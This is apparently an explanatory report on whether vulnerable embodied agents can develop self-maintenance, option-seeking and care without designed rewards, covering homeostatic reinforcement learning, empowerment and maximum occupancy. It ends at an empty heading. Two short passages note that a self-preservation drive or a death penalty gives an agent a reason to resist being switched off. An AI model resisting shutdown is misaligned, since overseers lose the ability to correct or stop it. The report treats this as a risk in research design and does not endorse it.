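# Can care and open-ended development arise in embodied agents without designed rewards?

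## The claim, and what counts as care, open-endedness and reward design

An embodied agent is a system whose sensors, actuators (the parts that act, such as muscles and motors) and decision process are part of the environment it acts in, so the environment can change or damage them. Animals and robots are both embodied agents. Animals keep themselves alive, continue learning and often look after one another, although nobody gave them those aims. For artificial agents, a designer usually decides in advance what counts as success. Researchers in robotics, neuroscience and artificial life have therefore asked whether an artificial agent with a body that can fail would develop the same behaviours, including caring for others, on its own.

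In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (October 2025) argue that being part of its environment and being able to die are enough to start an agent toward care and open-ended development. The group includes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and Daniel Polani, one of the three researchers who introduced the measure of control on which the argument depends.

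### The four links

The argument goes from vulnerability to self-maintenance, from there to a drive for options, and from that drive to regard for others.

Vulnerability comes from the two conditions, which Christov-Moore and colleagues name after ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that the environment can alter the agent's own parts. "Being-towards-death" means that the environment contains terminal states, which no action can leave, and that the agent drifts towards them unless it spends energy to stay away. Death in this proposal is permanent, whereas many simulations return a dead agent to the start for another attempt. Some changes are harder to reverse than others, and death is the extreme case. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that changes to its sensors, actuators or decision process make permanent death more likely.

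An agent in this position has to keep acting to go on existing. Its motivation to do so is the homeostatic drive, a measure of how far its internal variables are from the values it needs, which the agent acts to reduce. The claim that such striving is basic to any embodied agent draws on Spinoza, who held that each thing strives to persevere in its own being. But this striving does not follow from vulnerability alone. A robot lawnmower is part of its environment, wears out and runs down, but it does nothing about any of this unless someone programs it to. The drive has to come from either a designer or a history of selection that has removed the agents without it.

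The link to options is easier to accept, because an agent that cannot foresee threats does well to keep control over many possible futures. Christov-Moore and colleagues call the pursuit of such control a will-to-power, after Nietzsche. They measure it as empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. They also note that control in the short term can conflict with control in the long term. A sleeping animal, for example, gives up control for some hours to have more later.

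The proposal gives several different kinds of reasons why agents might develop regard for others. Agents that pool resources and share information can each end up with more control than they had alone. An agent with a model of its own body may reuse that model to predict other bodies, and its own welfare and theirs may come to overlap. An agent that is going to die may extend its striving past its own death by helping those who will outlast it. The proposal also acknowledges that one agent can increase its control by forcing another to serve it, at the other's expense. It predicts that the outcome will depend heavily on the surroundings and on the kinds of bodies the other agents have. It therefore claims only that care may arise in embodied agents under some circumstances, which it does not yet specify.

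Christov-Moore and colleagues present all this as a research programme and report no experiment of their own. Their questions for future work include the central claim, whether robust prosocial behaviour can emerge from embodiment alone. They supply definitions and a list of ways to make a simulated agent breakable: sensors that lose precision as a damage counter rises, motors that weaken, an energy store that every action drains, and memories that decay. They also write that their philosophical sources describe "a necessary path" from embodiment to care, which is a much stronger claim than the four links could support. If every link held, they would show that a body is one way to arrive at care, but would leave open whether a system without a body could get there another way.

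The third version of the paper has a different title, in which "Conditions" replaces "Contingencies", "Enable" replaces "Allow for", and "Generalization" replaces "Open-Endedness". "Enable" is a stronger claim than "Allow for", but generalization is a more modest goal than open-endedness, since it usually means coping with situations unlike those met in training, which an agent could do without producing anything new. The revised text adds a section of algorithmic and empirical support from existing studies, but still no experiment by the group. It describes other agents as relevant to an agent's survival instrumentally and, potentially, constitutively, meaning that they might become part of what the agent is maintaining. It also acknowledges that a drive for self-preservation carries a risk. An agent that works to avoid terminal states has, on the face of it, a reason to resist anyone who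 wants to switch it off.

The change from "contingencies" to "conditions" helps, because readers could easily have taken "contingencies" to mean accidents. The word meant the circumstances that come with having a body at all, such as being breakable and mortal. In a neighbouring literature, *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly uses "sensorimotor contingencies" for the regular ways in which perception depends on what a body can do.

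*Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that embodiment lies in the continual work of maintaining the body's function and integrity, not in having a body or moving it through space. On that view, a program that cannot move through physical space might be more embodied than a machine that walks. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat embodiment as a matter of degree, and hold that even an ordinary simulated learner has a little of it, because events in its environment alter its decision process. The claim can therefore be tested in simulation.

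### Where the idea comes from

Damasio had made part of the argument six years earlier in Man and Damasio (2019), *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Man and Damasio observed that researchers tend to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose goals. They wanted machines with an underlying goal of self-preservation, and thought that soft materials carrying electronic sensors could give a robot something like a skin, through which it would register a cut as a threat to itself. An imagined robot in Sims (2022), *Self-Concern Across Scales*, illustrates their objection well. It recognises threatening dogs correctly 99% of the time but makes no move to avoid being bitten. The robot does well at its designer's task, but the task has no bearing on anything that matters to the robot.

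Man and Damasio expected a vulnerable robot's basic goals to be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed", but they did not extend this to kindness. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their answer to the worry about dangerous robots, which is that a feeling machine would behave ethically given "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". A designer would have to install that link, so in the 2019 version of the idea, vulnerability by itself produces only concern for oneself. The later proposal is bolder mainly because its proponents hope concern for others will arise without a designer adding it.

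The other source is *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Buddhist scholars, computer scientists and biologists. It defines stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal one, care as "concern for stress relief", and intelligence as the capacity to find such relief. Agents differ in how far their concern reaches. A bacterium manages the sugar around it, while a dog probably cannot care about something happening a hundred miles away in two months. The paper suggests that an agent's concern will include others once the sensors that track its own state also track theirs. Its best example is gap junctions, channels that pass molecules directly from one cell into its neighbour. A cell that receives an injury signal this way cannot tell whose injury it was. On this account, the cells are as selfish as before but cooperate because the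 self they serve has grown.

This picture is attractive but incomplete, because a torturer's senses also face outwards. Doctor and colleagues consider a similar case, Māra, the Buddhist figure of evil, whose wish to keep every being from awakening is as other-directed as any saint's wish to help. They reply that wanting to keep things as they are demands less intelligence than wanting to transform them. That may be so, but it ranks the two drives without explaining why an agent would acquire the kind one. For care to arise, another's distress has to count as bad for the agent that perceives it, and somebody or something has to make it so.

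### Reward, policy and selection

Christov-Moore and colleagues state their proposal in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, usually a partial view of the state of its environment, and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, and a rule called the reward function assigns a number to what happened. The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions given observations, often with an element of chance. Training adjusts the policy so that the expected total of rewards goes up. Researchers commonly write this total as

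r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers and loses one for each collision. It may learn to drive carefully, but if the collision penalty is too large, it may learn to stand still, because training uses only the points and not what the designer meant by them. A flat battery matters to this robot only because it would prevent deliveries. In the embodied version, the policy produces an intention and an actuator turns it into an action, so the same intention has a different effect once a motor has worn down. The agent therefore has to learn about its own body to do anything else well.

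Evolution by selection needs no such number. Individuals in a population differ and pass on some of their traits to offspring. Traits that help individuals survive and reproduce become more common over generations. No individual has to aim at this or learn anything during its life. Selection and learning from rewards can also work together, as they do in animals. Selection has shaped what animals find rewarding, and they then learn from those rewards.

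### Care and open-endedness

Christov-Moore and colleagues describe care as activity that supports wellbeing and survival, in oneself and in others, out of intrinsic drives and not for external reward. This definition makes their claim hard to test. It combines looking after oneself with looking after others, and it rules out any helping that a designer rewarded, whatever the agent did. This report instead defines care by behaviour and leaves its origin open. Care here means behaviour that sustains another agent's survival or ability to act and leaves the helper worse off in some way. A robot that clears a doorway for its own use and happens to let another through has not cared for it, because it gave up nothing to help. The definition doesn't depend on feelings, so an agent that feeds its partner shows care whether or not it has any experiences. Registering another's distress without acting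 on it does not count as care.

Care is instrumental if it lasts only while helping the other serves the helper's own aims, and non-instrumental if it persists when the helper has nothing further to gain from the other. For example, a robot might recharge a partner because the partner opens doors for it. If an experimenter props all the doors open permanently and the recharging stops, the care was instrumental. If the recharging continues, it could still be a learned habit that has outlived its usefulness for a while, so the experimenter would have to give the robot time to discover that the doors no longer need opening before concluding that the care is non-instrumental. Several of the reasons that Christov-Moore and colleagues give for regard for others are instrumental on their face. They write that maintaining one's own viability may entail supporting that of others, which leaves open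 what happens when it does not. Their talk of an expanded self suggests non-instrumental care.

Open-endedness is the continued production of behaviours or artefacts that are new and can still be learned from. The first version of the proposal often applies "open-ended" to the environment instead, as in agents that thrive in open-ended surroundings, but an agent might cope with endless novelty around it without producing any. The argument connecting open-endedness to vulnerability is based on plasticity. A young child is highly exposed to its environment, and this exposure lets it learn and change far more than a sealed-off system could. On this argument, the trade-off is unavoidable because whatever can change for the better can also change for the worse.

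### Three senses of "without explicit reward design"

Explicit reward design means writing the wanted behaviour, such as helping, into the reward function in advance. "Without explicit reward design" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

In the task-free sense, the designer sets no task but still writes an objective, in the form of a general drive. The agent might earn reward for bringing its energy closer to a set point, the value at which its homeostatic drive is zero, or for keeping its options open. Researchers call these objectives intrinsic motivation because they concern the agent's relation to its environment rather than an external task. For a homeostatic drive, the designer chooses the variable, the set point and the rule that turns a deviation into reward. The drive can also depend on other agents. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic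 States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) set their agents no task, but in one condition they couple an agent's internal state directly to its partner's, so the partner's need affects the agent's drive. The obligatory link that Man and Damasio wanted is also task-free in this sense.

The self-regarding sense is stricter about content. The objective may be a general drive or a plain task reward, such as food collected, but it must include nothing about others, such as their energy, options or approval. If agents with such an objective help each other, the designer did not reward helping directly. The designer may still have built an incentive to help into the environment, for example by making food available only to agents that help.

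In the selection-only sense, there is no reward signal, only survival and reproduction. Simulated evolution often doesn't meet this standard. Sims points out that designers choose both the simulation's parameters and the criteria by which it scores fitness. A program that ranks agents by a score and copies the best effectively has a reward function, applied to lineages instead of lifetimes. A purer set-up has no fitness score and lets agents reproduce once they have gathered enough energy. The designer still decides how much energy a birth takes and whether the young start out beside their parents, and both choices could strongly affect whether selection favours care.

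Christov-Moore and colleagues switch between these senses. They propose agents that maximise empowerment, which is a general drive that someone writes down, and it is also self-regarding if it covers only the agent's own empowerment. They also contend that embodiment alone would produce the same behaviour, citing biological evolution as evidence. This is the selection-only claim, which requires much more from the body and its surroundings. Helping that appears under a coupled drive supports only the task-free reading. Support for the self-regarding reading would have to come from agents whose objective leaves out the partner, and support for the selection-only reading from agents that start with no objective.

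## How a body that can fail gives an agent something to maintain

The first step of the argument is that vulnerability leads to self-maintenance. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) start from sensitivity in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, the revised version of their proposal. An agent is sensitive to some part of its environment if that part can change how the agent's sensors, policy or actuators work. A camera, for example, is sensitive to dust because dust on the lens changes what it records. Sensitivity can also help an agent, as when it picks up a tool that works like an extra limb. In ordinary simulated learners, only the policy is sensitive. Events in the simulation cannot alter their senses, range of actions or learning algorithm.

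Integrity is the agent's ability to stay out of terminal states, and health is the likelihood that it will keep this ability over some period. An agent can lose its integrity well before it dies. For example, a drone over the sea may still be flying but have too little charge to reach land, so no policy can save it. Sensitivity becomes vulnerability when changes to the agent's parts threaten its integrity. The revised version also describes vulnerability as how easily an agent's future options collapse after a disturbance. Because this wording already describes damage as a loss of options, it makes the argument's next step, from self-maintenance to a drive for options, look easier than it is.

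How irreversible a change is depends on the time and energy needed to undo it. Anyone can put the lid back on a glass jar, but putting a smashed jar back together is close to impossible. Christov-Moore and colleagues count a robot's death as permanent even if a mechanic could restart it, because the robot itself can do nothing to leave that state. Less drastic changes can also permanently rule out some futures, so an agent's prospects depend on its history as well as its current state.

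### Death and the reset

Simulations usually divide training into episodes. A simulated robot that walks off a cliff starts the next episode with whatever its policy learned from the fall, so it can learn about cliffs by falling hundreds of times. An agent whose death is permanent cannot learn this way. To stay away from the edge, it has to rely on warnings it receives beforehand or on something already in place when it began to learn.

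Real death therefore makes learning harder, and it makes signals like hunger, which worsen gradually as death approaches, much more valuable. Christov-Moore and colleagues call the change in an agent's predicted integrity "valence". It is positive when the agent's prospects improve and negative when they worsen. If the agent predicts a decline that it cannot immediately correct, it experiences stress, a signal that its policy or its model of the world needs revising. To build such an agent, a designer has to turn these ideas into a number that it can learn from.

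### Turning need into reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supplied a way to do this. Their agent has several internal variables, such as energy and temperature, each with its own set point, and a single drive combines the deviations:

drive = (Σ |set point − current value|^m)^(1/n)

The sum runs over all the variables, and the modeller chooses m and n. If both equal 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance. The agent then earns reward for reducing the drive:

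reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

where β is a positive constant that sets the scale. Food has no fixed value under this rule. Its value depends on the state of the body that receives it.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) gives values we can use to work through the rule. The paper is mainly about agents whose drives include a partner's need, but the same formula works for a single agent. Energy has a set point of 0, and the drive is energy squared. Each step uses 0.003 energy for upkeep, a meal adds 0.1, and β is 100. If an agent at −0.30 eats, its energy becomes −0.30 − 0.003 + 0.1 = −0.203. Its drive falls from 0.0900 to about 0.0412, and β times that drop is about 4.9.

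| Energy before | Action | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | Eat | −0.803 | 0.8100 | 0.6448 | +16.5 |
| −0.30 | Eat | −0.203 | 0.0900 | 0.0412 | +4.9 |
| −0.30 | Do not eat | −0.303 | 0.0900 | 0.0918 | −0.18 |
| +0.05 | Eat | +0.147 | 0.0025 | 0.0216 | −1.9 |
| +0.05 | Do not eat | +0.047 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | +0.03 |

The same meal is very good for a starving agent and slightly bad for one that has had enough. An agent that looks only one step ahead does better to eat whenever its energy is below −0.047. An agent that earned a point per meal would keep eating at any energy level. In this simulation that would eventually kill it, because the episode ends if energy falls below −1 or rises above 1. An agent that starts at the set point and never eats survives about 333 steps, and one meal about every 33 steps is enough to replace the energy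 it uses.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that collecting as much of this reward as possible is equivalent to keeping the body as close as possible to its set points. For any route that ends at the set point, and with β equal to 1, a little algebra gives

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where γ is the number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The starting drive is the same for every route, so the route with the most reward is also the one with the least accumulated deviation. The equation also explains why the proof requires discounting. If γ were 1, the last term would vanish, and a quick recovery would earn exactly as much as a slow and dangerous one.

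Because the agent adds up deviations over time, it can learn to act before a deviation occurs. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a simulated animal heard a bell before each exposure to cold. At first its temperature fell every time. After training, it shivered when it heard the bell, and the extra heat offset the coming drop. The agent may also accept a larger deviation now to reduce the total over time, much as a fever raises the body's temperature above normal while it fights an infection.

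The shape of the drive also affects behaviour. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, show that if m is larger than n and both are above 1, the agent avoids risk, and a strong need in one variable reduces the value of satisfying another. The squared drive in the example also makes the agent avoid risk. Ignoring upkeep, an agent at −0.30 earns 5 points from one certain meal, but an average of only 4 from an even chance of two meals or none. However, if the modeller simply adds up the squared deviations, hunger no longer affects the value of water.

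Homeostatic reward makes an agent maintain a list of internal variables, which keeps it alive only if the list covers the ways it can die. Suppose an agent is exactly at its set point, next to a predator that kills instantly. Its drive is already zero, so its future rewards can add up to zero at best, and to slightly less as its energy drifts. If death stops the rewards, dying also yields zero, and the agent has no reason to move away. An agent at −0.30 does have a reason to stay alive, because it can still earn up to 9 points by eating. The problem doesn't arise in the food example, where the agent's energy has to move far from the set point, greatly reducing its reward, before it dies. A designer could fix the problem by counting damage as another internal variable or by penalizing death, although a penalty would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

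### What agents learned from homeostasis alone

Early studies of homeostatic learning used small problems with a few states and actions. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to low-level motor control, where the agent has to learn how to move as well as where to go. The paper compared different ways of turning a drive into a reward and found that the difference between successive drives worked best. With that reward, adaptive behaviour emerged when the agent directly optimised the homeostatic objective.

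The same four researchers extended this work in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024). They distinguished observations of the outside world, of the agent's own posture and movement, and of its internal state. They also related the homeostatic reward to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding a learner for progress towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Yoshida and colleagues recount in their 2025 review that agents in simulations of this type acquired whole-body movement as a side effect of regulating their internal states. Walking itself earned no reward, but the agents had to move to reach food, and food reduced the drive.

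*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* applied homeostatic reinforcement learning to a richer setting, Crafter, a simulated survival world used to test learning agents. The agent learned more skills there. It foraged, collected water, attacked enemies and built shelters to keep its internal variables near their set points. This is good evidence that a general drive can replace separate rewards for separate skills. However, the skills also depended heavily on the design of the world, because its makers had already made shelters possible and enemies dangerous.

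Other work studies how agents balance competing needs. In *planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated foragers had to balance several variables that decayed over time against the effort of moving. When resources were sparse, they planned ahead by stocking up. A larger test bed, *EVAAA*, gives agents four variables (satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage) in a three-dimensional world. According to AlphaGalileo's release *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, about a framework published in August 2026, training passes through four levels that introduce resources, obstacles and predators. Separate tests then put the agents in conditions they did not meet in training. In one, an agent has to weigh a resource against the risk of injury, which it can do because damage is one of its variables.

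All these agents regulate a body that is separate from their learning machinery. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) made the learning machinery itself vulnerable. Their neural networks classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and these items could raise or lower a network's learning rate, which is how much it changes after each example. Recognising items correctly therefore helped a network keep itself in working order. The researchers also changed which label each category of picture carried during training, and compared the networks at different rates of change.

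The vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones when the labels were changing, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. This fits the claim that exposure to harm can improve learning, since a network that can be disrupted can also change quickly when its old knowledge becomes useless. But a learning rate that rises at the right moments could help any network relearn, so the benefit may come from the adjustable learning rate more than from a need to maintain itself. The networks could not die, and the experimenters decided which items were good or bad for them.

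### How much the designer still decides

None of these experiments rewarded a named skill such as walking or building a shelter, so in the task-free sense the behaviour arose without explicit reward design. But the designer's choice of variables, set points and drive can matter a great deal. In the food example, moving the set point from 0 to 0.5 would change the reward for eating at +0.05 from −1.9 to about +7.8, so the agent would keep eating at levels where it previously stopped. In the optimal control study, changing the set point caused sudden switches between patterns of behaviour, even though the environment stayed the same.

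An agent's architecture also affects how well it meets its needs. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* compared agents that pursued all their needs through one combined measure with agents made of subagents, one for each need. The agents with subagents satisfied their needs much better overall. Bodily need alone does not determine how an agent should divide its attention between hunger and thirst, and a designer who decides this also shapes what the agent does.

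The obvious reply is that nobody chooses these numbers in a real body. Yoshida and Man argue that homeostatic parameters are fundamental to whether an agent can live and function. Their definition of vulnerability supports this reply. An agent is vulnerable when its internal state affects its ability to regulate that state, so maintaining itself gets harder as its condition worsens. A robot's battery cells fail below a certain voltage regardless of what its designer prefers, and a robot short of power may be too weak to reach its charger.

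In the early years of artificial intelligence, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby designed homeostats, machines that searched at random for settings that kept their essential variables stable. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, redefined their objective as maximising the probability of surviving over many steps. Suppose p is the chance of surviving the next step in a given internal state. The chance of surviving a whole sequence of states is the product of these values. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, if the drive in each state is defined as −log p, the sequence with the lowest total drive is the one the agent is most likely to survive. The drive then depends on the agent's actual chances of survival, so the designer has to measure it rather than invent it.

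In the food example, this approach might choose a different set point. Every energy level between −1 and 1 is survivable, but energy drifts downwards, so an agent that starts at 0.5 can go without food for about 500 steps, compared with 333 for one that starts at 0. If food is scarce and overeating is easy to avoid, the safest target is probably above 0. Viability sets the limits, but the best level within them depends on the risks of the particular environment.

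Even in living bodies, drives do not perfectly match what survival requires. In the peer reviews that eLife published with Keramati and Gutkin's paper, one reviewer cited obesity and drug-taking as plainly not homeostatic. This is a serious objection to a theory of human motivation. It matters less for the first link, which needs only some drive towards self-maintenance, but it weakens the reply that viability determines the drive. Selection probably shaped animal drives to suit past conditions, and a drive for sugar that once helped animals survive can harm them where sugar is abundant.

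Viability also doesn't explain where the drive to stay alive comes from, since a robot lawnmower can run down and do nothing about it. The reply therefore answers the objection that the numbers are arbitrary, but the designer still has to decide that staying alive should count.

### Simulated need and real precariousness

Enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science, holds that minds depend on the activity by which living things produce and maintain themselves. Its proponents have a more basic objection to these experiments. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009) that giving a robot a body and an internal variable to regulate does not give it concerns of its own. Ezequiel Di Paolo and other enactivists call organisms precarious because the processes that make them up would run down if the organism stopped sustaining them. A simulated agent's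 energy can fall to −1 without affecting the computer that runs it, and the agent "dies" because a line of code ends the episode.

Di Paolo had tried to narrow this gap with homeostatic adaptation, using simulated evolution to shape robots that adapt to keep their internal activity within bounds. *Emergence of Implicit World Models* (2024) places recent homeostatic agents in the same tradition and holds that an agent's existence, and its motivation to maintain it, come before motives such as curiosity. An enactivist could accept that order and still deny that a simulated agent has an existence to maintain.

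Shawn Beaulieu and Sam Kriegman illustrate this complaint in *Glamour muscles* with a phone. However urgent a programmer makes its low-battery warnings, running out of power has no consequence for the phone, because its owner can charge it the next day and it will work as before. Being perishable is not enough either, since soufflés and whirlpools fall apart and do nothing to prevent it. Beaulieu and Kriegman add that a computer given power only when it did something people liked would learn nothing from this, because computers are not organised to act for the sake of energy.

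Sims gives the best reply. He accepts that artificial agents do not age or die as organisms do, but argues that they may not have to undergo the same processes, and that processes with a similar function might be enough. This seems right for a claim about behaviour. If an agent in a simulation learns to find food, avoid injury and store supplies, it has learned to maintain itself within that world, whatever the computer running the simulation is doing. The enactive objection would be stronger against a claim that the agent feels hunger or that its survival matters to it. The 2026 framework paper makes no such claim, and warns against treating the regulation of internal states as evidence of experience.

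The objection does expose a practical limit, however, because a simulated agent can have only the needs that its programmers thought to include. Vibration can loosen a physical robot's joints and heat can distort its memory, but a simulated agent faces these problems only if someone writes them into the program.

Beaulieu and Kriegman also doubt that a physical body adds anything in principle. They see no fundamental difference between choosing movements in a room and choosing words in a conversation. A robot influences what it observes next, which may help it learn cause and effect faster, but a program without a body could learn the same things from enough data. Designers also fix in advance what a typical robot can sense and how it can act. Such a robot is a useful tool for problems that involve movement, but its body gives it no special route to intelligence or self-concern.

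This objection is strong against the view that legs or cameras are enough. It is weaker against Christov-Moore and colleagues, who define embodiment by what the environment can do to the agent and allow that simulated agents can have it to some degree. They can accept that a physical body isn't necessary in principle and still argue that it matters in practice, because a physical part responds to many things its designer never intended it to. Engineers usually treat this as a fault. The cyberneticist Gordon Pask, whom Beaulieu and Kriegman quote, observed that an electronic valve is a bad valve to the extent that it also responds to temperature or vibration.

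Pask also showed that such faults could be useful. He grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy for further growth only where a circuit's output showed some sensitivity to sound. The circuits became vibration sensors, although he had not designed any component to detect vibration. Pask still set the goal by rewarding sensitivity to sound, but the way the circuits achieved it came from the material. A simulation could have reproduced this only if its programmers had known in advance how growing metal responds to sound.

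## From staying alive to keeping options open

A homeostatic drive responds only to dangers that its internal variables register. This is one reason for a mortal agent to seek control over many futures, as Christov-Moore and colleagues propose. An agent with many courses of action is more likely to have one that works when something unexpected happens. A rabbit whose burrow has several exits can escape a fox at the front or a collapsed tunnel at the back without having to predict which will happen.

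In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv made a similar case from evolution. They doubted that death alone gives evolution enough feedback, because populations are finite and often small, and argued that individuals would survive better with a local measure of how well placed they were. Sugar concentration is such a measure for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. In each case, having more means being able to do more. They proposed measuring that ability directly and summed up the resulting rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

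### Measuring control in bits

Their measure, empowerment, comes from the theory of communication. An engineer can ask how much information a telephone line carries from the speaker to the listener. In the same way, we can ask how much information an agent's actions carry through the environment to its own sensors:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register after the last one. I(A; S) is their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action sequence. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to sensors, and they measure it in bits. Empowerment is zero if every action sequence leads to the same sensor reading, however many actions there are, and one bit if the agent can reliably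 produce either of two different readings.

When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the simplest example, a grid where an agent can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put, and always senses its position. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same place, so the agent can reach only 13 cells. At the end of a corridor it can reach three cells, the one it is in and the next two.

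| Situation | Outcomes after two steps | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 13 | log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits |
| Dead end | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Death | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

In Klyubin and colleagues' ten-by-ten maze, two-step empowerment ranged from 1.58 to 3.70 bits. The last row follows from their suggestion of adding a predator to the maze. Once the predator has eaten the agent, all the agent's actions have the same effect.

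Unreliable actions lower empowerment. Suppose an agent can only go left or right, and each action has a 10% chance of moving it the wrong way. It still has two possible outcomes, but its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In the open grid, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that the agent can see and push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits nearby, because the agent can then control the box's position as well as its own. If the agent's sensors don't register the box, the box adds nothing. Klyubin and colleagues describe an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce flashes of light visible to its own eyes. Because empowerment counts control whether or not it helps the agent live, selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flashes, even if they were of no use to the animal.

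Empowerment in its original sense also counts control that the agent never exercises. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares a hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there with one who picks a trail and walks down it. An agent that maximises this kind of empowerment is like the first hiker, because it goes where it could do many things and then has no further reason to do any of them.

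### Keeping future paths varied

The maximum occupancy principle does give an agent a reason to use its options. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act to make their future paths of actions and states as varied as possible. They measure variety as entropy, which is zero when only one thing can happen and ln k when k things are equally likely. The agent chooses its policy to maximise

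value = expected total of γᵗ × [α × H(action) + β × H(next state)]

where the total runs over all future steps t, and γ discounts later steps as before. H(action) is the entropy of the agent's own choice in its current state. H(next state) is the uncertainty that remains about what happens next once it has acted. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts.

A dead agent has one action, staying dead, and one possible next state, so both entropies are zero at every later step. A living agent can still add to its total. Suppose it has five actions, γ is 0.99, α is 1 and β is 0. Each step then adds at most ln 5, about 1.61, and a whole future adds at most about 161, all of which the agent loses if it dies. Unlike the homeostatic agent at its set point beside a predator, this agent therefore has a good reason to avoid instant death, although nobody has rewarded it for surviving.

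In one of their simulations, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this with an agent that had nine actions and lived in a grid of four rooms, each with a food source. Every step used one unit of energy, a meal restored 10, and the agent could store up to 100. Over 50,000 steps it ranged through all four rooms, but when its energy was low it went to food with almost no variation. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, even though the researchers had added enough randomness to its choices to make its survival match the first agent's. A third agent that moved purely at random starved before it had seen much of the grid.

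Other tests bear more directly on the link from survival to options, because they compared maximum occupancy with an agent that earned one point for every step it stayed alive. In a world with a cat, a food source and a safe home, the maximum occupancy mouse lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran for the food. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. The mouse rewarded for survival also lured the cat around the obstacle, but went clockwise in up to 90% of cases.

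The survival reward also produced little variety in a task where the agent balanced a pole on a cart and died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge. The agent with the survival reward kept the pole close to upright, whereas the maximum occupancy agent swung it from side to side. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin under maximum occupancy, but with a survival reward it spent long periods in one place.

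In these comparisons, rewarding survival was enough to keep the agents' options open, but it didn't make them vary what they did, so it is no substitute for a drive to occupy many paths. It kept options open because the pole is safest when upright, which is also where three-step empowerment is highest. Agents that maximised empowerment therefore followed similar paths to those that maximised survival.

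A higher β, the weight on unpredictable states, can shorten an agent's life. When the researchers made the cart's controls unreliable in half of its track, agents with a higher β spent more time in that half, and for some settings they survived for a substantially shorter time. The weight has a different effect when the unpredictability comes from another agent, as in an experiment with a pet behind a fence.

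### What the two drives have in common

Mutual information can be rewritten as a difference between two entropies:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S given A)

Empowerment is therefore the variety of what the agent might observe, minus the part its actions don't determine. In the open grid the second term is zero, so all 3.70 bits count. In front of a television showing static, the two terms are equal and empowerment is zero. If β is above zero, the maximum occupancy principle adds this uncontrolled variety instead of subtracting it.

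Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, places both drives in one family because each maximizes variety subject to a constraint. For empowerment, the constraint is that the variety stays under the agent's control. Kiefer compares them with active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to reduce its uncertainty and to make its observations match built-in expectations. Those expectations can work like set points, so the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit.

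Kiefer argues that the maximum occupancy principle contains such a constraint implicitly, in how the model divides the world into actions and states. If the model instead let a dead agent keep choosing among five actions that did nothing, then with β at zero the agent would earn ln 5 per step forever, and it would have no reason to eat while alive.

A smaller change to the formula has a similar effect. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider measuring the agent's choices against a default policy that picks every available action equally often. The reward per step then becomes H(action) − ln k, where k is the number of available actions, so the agent no longer gains from having many actions. With β at zero, the most reward it can get while alive is zero, the same as when it is dead.

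Dead animals have no actions, so a model that gives them none reflects a fact about bodies, not a preference added by the designer. But the designer still has to choose a formula in which having more actions is better, and mortality alone doesn't determine the choice between that formula and the other one.

### Exploration against survival

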